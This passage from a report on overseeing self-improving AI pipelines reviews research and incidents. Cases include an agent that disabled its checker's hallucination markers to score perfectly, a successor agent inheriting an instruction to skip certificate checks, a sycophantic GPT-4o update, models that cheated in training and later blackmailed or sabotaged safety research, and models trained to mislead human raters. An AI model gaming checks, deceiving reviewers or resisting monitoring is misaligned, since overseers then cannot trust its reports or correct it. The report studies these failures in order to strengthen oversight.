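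METR faced this problem as an outside reviewer. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's later study of Anthropic's progress drew on internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before publication to protect confidential information. METR warned readers that they would have to trust its judgement more than usual.

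Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have. This access would help them find faults but would not by itself give them the authority to stop a training run.

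## What goes wrong when nobody checks

A self-improving pipeline can get worse while its own measurements improve. The table lists the main ways this can happen. Someone who saw only the pipeline's scores and logs would have little reason to worry about any of them.

| Failure | How it looks from inside the loop | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model collapse | Each new model fits its training data well | Comparison with older outside data, especially rare cases |
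| Verifier bias | The verifier rejects as many high values as low ones | Fresh examples with known answers |
| Errors shared by model and rater | The raters agree | A checker that makes different mistakes |
| Reward hacking | The score rises, sometimes to the maximum | A reading of what changed, or a measurement the system can't edit |
| Inherited instructions | Later versions pass clean tests | An inspection of the instructions and of new output |
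| Self-approved code | The model rates its own code more highly | Tests that run the code and check its answers |
| An overused benchmark | New versions keep beating old ones | Cases that played no part in choosing between versions |
| Optimizing for approval | Users give higher ratings | Tests for flattery, and testers who can delay a release |
| Misconduct that spreads | The training tasks pass | Tests in situations unlike the training tasks |
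| Inherited traits | The training data pass every filter | Tests that use the same prompt as training did |

Human review can fail to prevent these problems for different reasons. Sometimes nobody looks at a change before the system adopts it. Sometimes a tester has doubts and the company goes ahead anyway. And sometimes a person could read every training example without finding anything wrong. Adding a reviewer helps only in the first case. In the second, testers need more authority, and in the third, reviewers need better tools for finding faults.

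### A perfect score for hiding the fault

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The language model inside the agent stays fixed, but the agent's tools, instructions and workflow can change. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive with its own score. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

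No person approved these changes. The researchers kept the agents in sealed computing environments with time limits, monitored their performance and code, and stored a full history of the changes.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to repair a fault in which the language model, after a long session, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call instead of making a real one. In one example, it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers had the agent's program add markers to its record of every real tool call, so if a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a call. Each agent could score up to 1 for avoiding imaginary calls, and up to 2 if it also used real tools throughout. Scores were averaged over three tasks.

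Over 150 iterations, one line of agents made real progress. It improved the records of tool use, tried removing invented calls from the output, and scored 1.67 out of 2.0. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. It had removed the markers that the checker used to detect invented calls, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

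A system that relies on unchecked scores then builds on the cheat. Because this system chooses parents roughly in proportion to their scores, an agent with a score of 2.0 would be about 20% more likely to be chosen than an equally explored agent with a score of 1.67. The higher-scoring agent's offspring would start with the checker already disabled.

The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that they cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code was not enough, because the agent controlled the evidence the checker relied on. Anyone who read the change could have spotted the trick, and a program that counted tool calls from outside the agent's own code would probably have caught it too.

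This is a single run with a language model from 2024, so we can't tell from it how common such cheating is, but it shows that cheating can be easier to find than a real solution. The partial repair took more work and earned a lower score.

### Instructions that outlive their cause

Later versions of a system can inherit a fault even after the conditions that caused it are gone. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both a second agent and its own method of making revisions. Some of the test tasks involved websites with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. Programs check a site's certificate to help confirm that they have reached the right server. To get through these tasks, the first agent gave the second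 a standing instruction to skip that check.

Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks unrelated to the original ones. They continued to do so after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Presumably the instruction survived because nothing in the clean tasks penalised it.

CARE tries to avoid this danger by keeping cases caused by a broken tool out of the training data. A developer who discovers contaminated tasks must also look for what the system has already learned from them. Going back to an earlier version works only if the developer knows when the contamination began.

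Anyone who read the instructions would easily see the fault, but a benchmark that measures only whether code works would miss it. Pu and colleagues add that if a system can change how it tests, audits or restores its own versions, people have to reassess those safeguards after each such change, because earlier safety tests may apply to a process that no longer exists.

### Code that passes its author's review

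A model can also review its own code before training on it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared self-review with no review and with simple automatic filters, using four small coding models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a review method selected 5,000 samples, and the next version trained on them.

One automatic filter accepted any program that Python could compile, which mainly means any program that followed the language's grammar. Another rejected short or repetitive programs. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept a quarter of them, either those it gave the highest probability or those it rated best when labeling each program good or bad.

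Song and colleagues also show how self-review can lose its effect. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*)*r*(*c*) / Σ*p*(*c*′)*r*(*c*′).

If the reviewer has the same probability of accepting each output the model is likely to write, that probability cancels out and *q* equals *p*. The model is then copying itself, as if there were no review.

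Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then about 67% of the accepted programs are correct. If training makes the reviewer more lenient until it accepts 90% of both kinds, only 40% of the accepted programs are correct. The acceptance rate rises from 54% to 90%, which might look as if the code has improved. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated their own programs. The ratings rose while the share of programming problems solved fell.

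The next table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a standard set of short programming tasks. For each model, it gives the automatic filter and the form of self-review that did best on this test.

| Model | Before | After 5 rounds, no review | Best automatic filter | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion weights | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
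| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every method. Self-review gave the best result for three of the four models, which counts against the claim that external review is safer. On MBPP+, another set of basic problems, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no review than with either method in the table.

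The automatic filters were weak, however. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, the compilation filter raised the share of runnable training programs from 33.4% to 89.8%, but a program that runs can still return the wrong answer. The filter was also much less selective than self-review. It kept 5,000 of about 5,568 programs, while self-review kept 5,000 of 20,000. Some of self-review's apparent advantage may come from having more programs to choose from.

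Song and colleagues call the automatic filters "human-style" review, but no person reviewed the code. The experiment therefore can't show what human reviewers would have achieved. It also supports only part of the paper's conclusion that stable training needs external verification. The self-review ratings stopped reflecting whether the code was correct, but the external filters didn't produce stable training either.

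Adding outside data did not stop the decline. With compilation filtering alone, one model kept about 25% of its original score after five rounds. When fresh, verified code made up 5% of the training set, it kept 18%. In the earlier experiment on Wikipedia articles, by contrast, keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage.

Small differences between these results shouldn't carry much weight. Song and colleagues randomly reversed some of the filter's decisions. Without reversals, one model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score. It kept 4% when 5% of the decisions were reversed, but 26% when 20% were reversed. There is no obvious reason a worse filter would help, so chance probably has a large effect on any single run. The overall decline is much more convincing because it appears in all four models.

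### Wearing out a benchmark

Even a sound test can become misleading when a pipeline uses it repeatedly. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study promotions in which a new version replaces the current one after doing better on a fixed set of test cases.

Suppose a new version and the current one give different results on 100 cases, and the new one is right on 60 of them. If the two are equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the new version is 2.8%. This seems like reasonable evidence for the new version if it is the only candidate tested. But if the pipeline tries eight candidates that are each only as good as the current version, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is about 21%. Over 200 such rounds, it would happen about 41 times.

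Statisticians can correct for the number of comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each one. The usual correction assumes that nobody used the test cases to design the candidates. A self-improving pipeline violates this assumption because it builds new candidates on changes that scored well on the same cases. A candidate may then win because it fits quirks in the test set.

Sun and colleagues propose a method called REUSE, which limits the feedback the system receives from each test to which candidate, if any, was promoted. The system receives no scores or results for individual cases, so the test set can influence later candidates only through the history of promotions.

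This makes the possible influence countable. If *p* promotions have taken place before round *t*, and each round has *K* candidates, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*)*K*^*p* possible histories, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds produced a promotion. REUSE divides a total permitted error rate α among the comparisons that could arise from all of these histories. Each comparison gets

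δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) C(*t* − 1, *p*) *K*^(*p*+1)].

With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is 0.16% in the first round and about 0.0005% in the third, after one promotion. Dividing α equally among eight candidates in each of 200 rounds would keep δ at about 0.003% throughout. REUSE is therefore more lenient than an equal split at the start, when a poor first version leaves room for large improvements, but soon becomes much stricter.

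If the method's assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. A stricter threshold makes small improvements harder to detect, so a long-running pipeline will eventually need a larger test set or a fresh one.

To test the method, Sun and colleagues had a small language model adjust a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes per round. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples, which the system never used, to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. The results below are from 30 runs with 2,000 test cases.

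| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | Final gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best scorer if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Search among a population of high scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Test each candidate at the usual 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% equally among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

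In the population search, 20.7% of promotions were false. Using 10,000 test cases reduced the number, but the rule that simply promoted the best scorer still made 71 false promotions.

That rule still ended with as large a gain as REUSE, so its false promotions can't have done much lasting harm here. A promotion counted as false if the new version brought no improvement, even if it was no worse. Such mistakes would matter more if every promotion led to an expensive training run or a public release. They would also mislead an overseer who took 13 promotions to mean 13 improvements. Forest classification is a small and forgiving task, and Sun and colleagues have not yet tried the method on coding agents or language model training.

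REUSE needs no human judge, only hidden data and a rule that the system can't change. But it assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the work that matters. It can confirm that a higher score would hold up on similar cases, but not that the score measures the right thing. For example, the agent that removed its own markers would have fooled the same checker on new cases too.

Gains can be real even when a benchmark is reused. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read detailed logs from the benchmark used to select them, which REUSE would forbid. Yet the best agent developed on SWE-bench Verified solved 28.9% of tasks on Polyglot, a separate benchmark covering several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Because it had never been tested on Polyglot during development, much of the improvement must have been real.

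### Doubts that didn't stop a release

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went wrong even though people had tested the model. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

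A small example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval enters the total with weight *w*, the flattering reply wins when

0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.5*w*,

which means when *w* is greater than 0.5. Neither source of reward has changed its opinion of either reply. Only their relative weight has changed, and training now pushes the model in the opposite direction.

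People supplied the ratings, so this loop did have human labels. However, users can tell whether a reply is pleasant without knowing whether it is accurate or wise, so millions of their ratings can all favour the same mistake.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's other evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a limited comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test that specifically measured flattery. It released the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

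The testers had noticed a possible fault, but the numerical evidence suggested otherwise. Asking more users to rate replies would have strengthened that evidence. Measuring flattery might have produced evidence to support the testers' doubts. Even without such a measure, a rule that unexplained doubts delay a release would have given their doubts some weight. The rule would also delay some harmless changes, because testers will sometimes object to them.

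### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Reward hacking in programming exercises can have worse effects than bad code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in programming environments also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research (summarised in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). Some pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

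Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They made the test cases for 103 programming problems incorrect, so a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs for those particular tests. The instructions hinted at both tricks. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing.

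The researchers next put the model in situations unrelated to programming exercises. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by inventing evidence against a human colleague. An automated auditor also held a range of longer conversations with it. The overall score averaged ten measures, and a higher score meant more misconduct.

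Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in runs where the environment had been repaired so that the tricks didn't work. Repairing the environment is therefore the most direct remedy, but the developer must find the weaknesses before the model does.

A single change to the instructions also worked. During training, the researchers told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. A likely explanation is that a model trained to do something it treats as forbidden learns to ignore prohibitions in general, and that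 permission limits what it learns to the cheating itself.

Both models cheated during training, so an observer could not have told from the cheating which one would later blackmail an employer. The difference appeared only in tests outside programming. Inoculation also doesn't fix the original problem, because a model rewarded for tricks still hasn't learned to solve the exercises.

Jose and Stastny wanted a remedy that would survive later training, when the developer might no longer control the instructions. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents they had generated, which presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model seemed to accept the idea. It spoke favourably of reward hacking when asked, kept this view in debates and under hostile instructions, and approved of its own cheating.

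After reinforcement learning, this model behaved worse than one that had never read the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five ordinary runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that its four runs would have the four highest scores of the nine would be 1/126, or about 0.8%.

The documents had already caused some misconduct before reinforcement learning began, mostly in the blackmail test. But even the more demanding interviews gave the wrong impression of what later training would do. This matters in a self-improving pipeline because a version that passes its safety tests becomes the starting point for more training, and testing a model's stated beliefs can't guarantee how its successor will behave.

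Documents of this kind could influence later training when they created a new association. In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that breaking an existing association, such as the one between cheating and being untrustworthy, is harder than creating a new one.

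Other studies found smaller effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behaviour, the same as a comparison model, but an internal pattern associated with a toxic character became more active during the test. The researchers suggest that this might give an early warning. Their model imitated examples of cheating instead of discovering tricks through reinforcement learning, which may explain the milder result. Golechha and colleagues, whose work Jose and Stastny cite, saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

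The environment in *Shallow Beliefs* was also an extreme case. Every problem had faulty tests, and the model received hints about how to cheat. A real training set with a few bad tests would encourage cheating much less. AI judges produced all the misconduct scores, so any systematic errors in their scoring would affect the results, though these errors could explain the gap between the groups only if they affected the groups differently.

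### Traits that pass through filtered data

Even having a person read all of the training data may not help. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied when it occurs.

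In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model then trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. It never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may name cats and even joke about them.

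The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. One explanation is that when a model raises the probability of some outputs, it also raises that of unrelated ones, so a student that copies the teacher's digits picks up part of the preference that led to them. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when training ignored the digits on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. A person reading the lists can't recognise those digits, but a program could find them by comparing the two models' predictions.

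Self-improving pipelines often meet the condition of a shared base model, because a model's successor usually starts from the same weights. Using a teacher from another model family should avoid this particular problem.

It may also matter how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W*₀ is a table of original weights, the new table is

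*W* = *W*₀ + *kBA*,

where *k* is a fixed scale, *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. The number of columns in *B*, which equals the number of rows in *A*, is called the rank. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

The effect was weak at very low LoRA ranks, strongest at middle ranks, and weak again at high ranks. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass on at all. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. They conclude that it is a fragile product of LoRA's settings.

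That is reassuring for a developer who trains every weight, but LoRA is common, and *Shallow Beliefs* used it too. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 and 7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in much larger OpenAI models, using the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains them. An animal preference is also harmless and easy to measure. These experiments don't establish whether a complicated trait, such as a tendency to deceive, would pass on as easily.

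This fragility makes the student hard to test. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a short opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% with an instruction that identified it as Qwen, its real name. An auditor who used only one of the last two setups would have found little sign of the preference for wolves.

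## What human review can catch and where to spend it

A person who reviews a pipeline's doubtful cases is acting as a verifier. Like other verifiers, people accept some bad work and reject some good work, and their error rates change with working conditions. Developers can measure those rates, and the evidence so far is good reason to do so before relying on human review.

### Why monitoring is difficult

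Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The risk is greater when people see a suggestion before forming their own view, an effect known as anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to people who supervise AI agents. A supervisor who gets many routine approval requests in a row may eventually stop reading them closely.

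In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Operators who no longer do the routine work lose practice and follow events less closely. But they still have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill and knowledge of the situation matter most. An engineer who writes data filters every week may see at once that a new one discards too much. After a year of approving filters written by an agent, the same engineer would first need a reason to suspect the filter, and might then need an hour to work out what it does.

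Some experiments support parts of this argument. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI weakened their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. In a study of essay writing, people who relied on a language model remembered less. These studies tested learning and writing rather than months of professional review, so they can't show how far AI developers' skills have declined. The evidence from inside the companies is mostly anecdotal. For example, Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

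Working conditions can also improve review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

### Training on human approval

Training may also make faults harder for people to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of 7 billion weights. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Both were trained with rewards that imitated human judgement. The question-answering rewards came from reward models trained on people's ratings. The programming reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests available, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

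Human raters then judged output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could run the programs. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers they accepted on the questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The models had hardly improved at either task. In the worst case, raters misjudged 58.5% of all answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

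The raters were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 87% of the questions had become unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the passages. When they repeated the training for one of the two question-answering set-ups with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming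 model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

Their critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. But the flawed set-up still illustrates a danger. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check it, the model can raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. A self-improving pipeline could reach the same condition without any bug, once its tasks become too hard for both the model and its raters. Even before the training, capable people who had ten minutes and could run the code accepted nearly a third of the wrong programs.

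### A feedback loop through the reviewers

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that weaker human review could make later models harder to review. Some steps in their argument have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens skills that reviewers need | Experiments on learning and writing support this; long-term effects on professional reviewers are uncertain |
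| Tired or detached reviewers approve work too readily | Studies of automation bias support this, and developers report it about themselves |
| Developers use those approvals as a training signal | Training on human ratings is common; how often approvals of agents' plans enter training is unclear |
| Models learn to produce work that is easy to approve | The GPT-4o update is an example with ordinary users; the evidence from Wen and colleagues is disputed |
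| The new output weakens review further | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no case in which every step occurred. The argument is plausible because the loop could arise without anyone wanting weak oversight. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of sound plans and 30% of faulty ones, and each approval earns a reward of 1. A sound plan earns 0.65 more on average than a faulty one. If tired reviewers approve 80% of the faulty plans, the advantage falls to 0.15. If confident summaries then raised approval of faulty plans by another 20 percentage points, to 100%, those plans would earn more than plainly written sound plans, and training would favour them.

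Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies that work even when reviewers don't realise their attention has slipped. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as OpenAI's engineers did in the SWE-bench Pro audit. Someone else can re-examine a sample of past decisions. A developer can plant known errors among the items for review. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

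Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and people can plant only the kinds they have thought of. The developer must also remove the planted errors before training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that reviewers may learn to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

Another danger is that human reviewers may use AI to do their reviewing. In September, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading (cited in McClune, 2026, *AI's human in the loop means you*).

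### More changes than people can read

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that "human code review has become a new bottleneck". Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At the same reading speed, a daily review that took one hour in 2024 would take eight. Anthropic says the number of lines overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read them.

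*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, more than double the earlier figure of 21.2.

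AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to starting and continuing to use AI, based on their stricter estimate, which compares developers within the same month. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half.

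People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the percentage they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people commented on about 39, and 11 had no human review. Later there were about 310, and people commented on about 65 of them. Another 99 had no human review, roughly nine times as many as at the start.

Bodkin and colleagues compared human code review in open-source projects from 224 organisations in the second quarter of 2026 with early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell below 30%.

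In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests written jointly by people and AI had no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied got more comments on average than human ones, although they were merged faster. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Because changes are getting larger, reviewers can give each change as much attention as before but less to each line. Comment counts also don't show whether reviewers found faults or asked for explanations.

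### What flat revert rates show

The extra output did not cause an obvious drop in quality at the company. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

If the new code had often crashed the product or broken important features, customers and automated tests would probably have exposed the problems, and the reversal rate would have risen. The flat rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden increase in obvious faults.

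The revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody notices. It is roughly the share of changes that are faulty multiplied by the chance that someone notices the fault and reverses the change. The rate is 1% if 2% of changes are faulty and developers reverse half of them, but it is also 1% if 4% are faulty and developers reverse a quarter. Human reviewers were examining a smaller share of the code, so the chance that a fault was noticed and reversed may have fallen.

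Growth in the number of changes can hide faults that take a long time to appear. Suppose developers reverse 1% of all changes, each a year after it was made, and monthly volume grows 3.1-fold in that year. Reversals would then make up only about 0.3% of the month's pull requests. Developers may also repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

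The merge rate is even harder to interpret because it depends partly on how strict reviewers are. A high rate could mean that the work is good or that reviewers approve it without reading it.

In a training pipeline, reversing a change may not undo its effects. If a faulty filter has shaped the training data, restoring the old filter doesn't fix a model already trained on that data. The developer may have to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it, which costs much more than reversing a few lines of code.

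### How much a random audit can rule out

Since people can't read everything, a developer may ask them to check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the items is faulty and reviewers notice a share *d* of the faults they see. The chance that they find nothing in *n* random items is

(1 − *dp*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence. For small fault rates, the answer is approximately

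*p* = 3/(*dn*).

If reviewers notice every fault, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the fault rate below about 1%, which still allows about 10,000 bad items in a million. If they notice only half the faults, the limit is about 2%, or 20,000 bad items. Assuming that they miss half is reasonable, since Wen and colleagues' raters missed 47.9% of the wrong programs that the model wrote after training. The table assumes ten minutes per item, the time those raters had for each program.

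| Items reviewed without finding a fault | Highest likely fault rate, all faults noticed | Highest likely fault rate, half noticed | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 5,000 hours |

Ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers notice only half of the faults, it takes 60,000 reviews. Finding one fault in 300 items raises the upper limit on the fault rate from about 1% to 1.6%, even if the developer removes the faulty item.

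As with AI raters, a second reviewer adds little if both miss the same faults. If they miss them for lack of time, the developer would do better to give one reviewer twice as much time.

A million items may also come from far fewer sources. Suppose 1,000 practice environments each supply 1,000 items, and a broken grader makes every item from one environment faulty, which is 0.1% of the data. A random sample of 1,000 items would include at least one faulty item 63% of the time, while a sample of one item per environment would always include one. If only a tenth of that environment's items were faulty, either method would find one only about 10% of the time. Sampling by source is therefore an efficient way to find a source that is faulty throughout, but finding scattered faults reliably requires a larger audit.

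### Random audits and uncertain cases

Reviewers find many more faults per hour if software sends them the cases it is least sure about. CARE, for example, refers unclear cases to people. Suppose a monitor flags 20,000 of a million items as uncertain, and that 20% of those are faulty but only 0.5% of the rest are. A reviewer who checks 300 flagged items will find about 60 faults, compared with two or three in 300 items drawn at random from the whole collection.

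But the unflagged items contain 4,900 faults and the flagged items 4,000. Even if people corrected every flagged item, more than half of the faults would remain. The monitor was confident in its judgment of the unflagged items, so some of their faults may come from blind spots it shares with the model in training. To estimate how many such faults there are, a developer needs to check a random sample of the unflagged items, even though most of the time spent checking will turn up nothing.

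Bodkin and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches in an audit that tests people instead of items. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a new training recipe, and studies it without telling the people responsible. Those people then have to explain, at short notice and without AI help, how it works, why they chose that design and how it can fail. They don't have to explain what nobody understands, such as why a network's weights produce a particular behaviour. If they fail, the company pauses work on the project and any release that depends on it until they can show that they understand it.

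If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. These numbers are manageable because the aim is to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which would affect many projects, rather than a rare fault.

No AI company has yet tried these audits. A team that understands its work but has made a bad decision could also pass them. Bodkin and colleagues reject AI review as a substitute because nobody has proved that it is adequate. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but nobody has proved that human review is adequate either. Their stronger argument is that a person who approves work without understanding it adds nothing to the check.

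### Protected tests and points of approval

People can also write test cases and keep them hidden from the pipeline. Unlike a random audit of the training data, these tests check the trained model, so they can reveal a bad trait even when every training item looks harmless, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. Once people have written the cases, a program can often score every new version of the model on them. But the tests cover only what people thought to test, and like any benchmark they can contain errors and become less reliable with repeated use.

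Someone has to decide whether the evidence from each of these methods is good enough to proceed. They can decide before the data enter training, before the company uses the new model internally, or before it releases the model publicly. CARE's approval step comes after training, at promotion.

Approval before training is especially valuable because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, flaws that reach a trained model are expensive to correct and may be impossible to detect. But the approver can't yet see how the model will behave. Approval before release can draw on tests of the finished model, but by then the company may have been using it for months to write code or generate data for its successor. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent serious incidents involved models that were not yet public, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. A pipeline whose models help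 build their successors therefore also needs an approval step before internal use.

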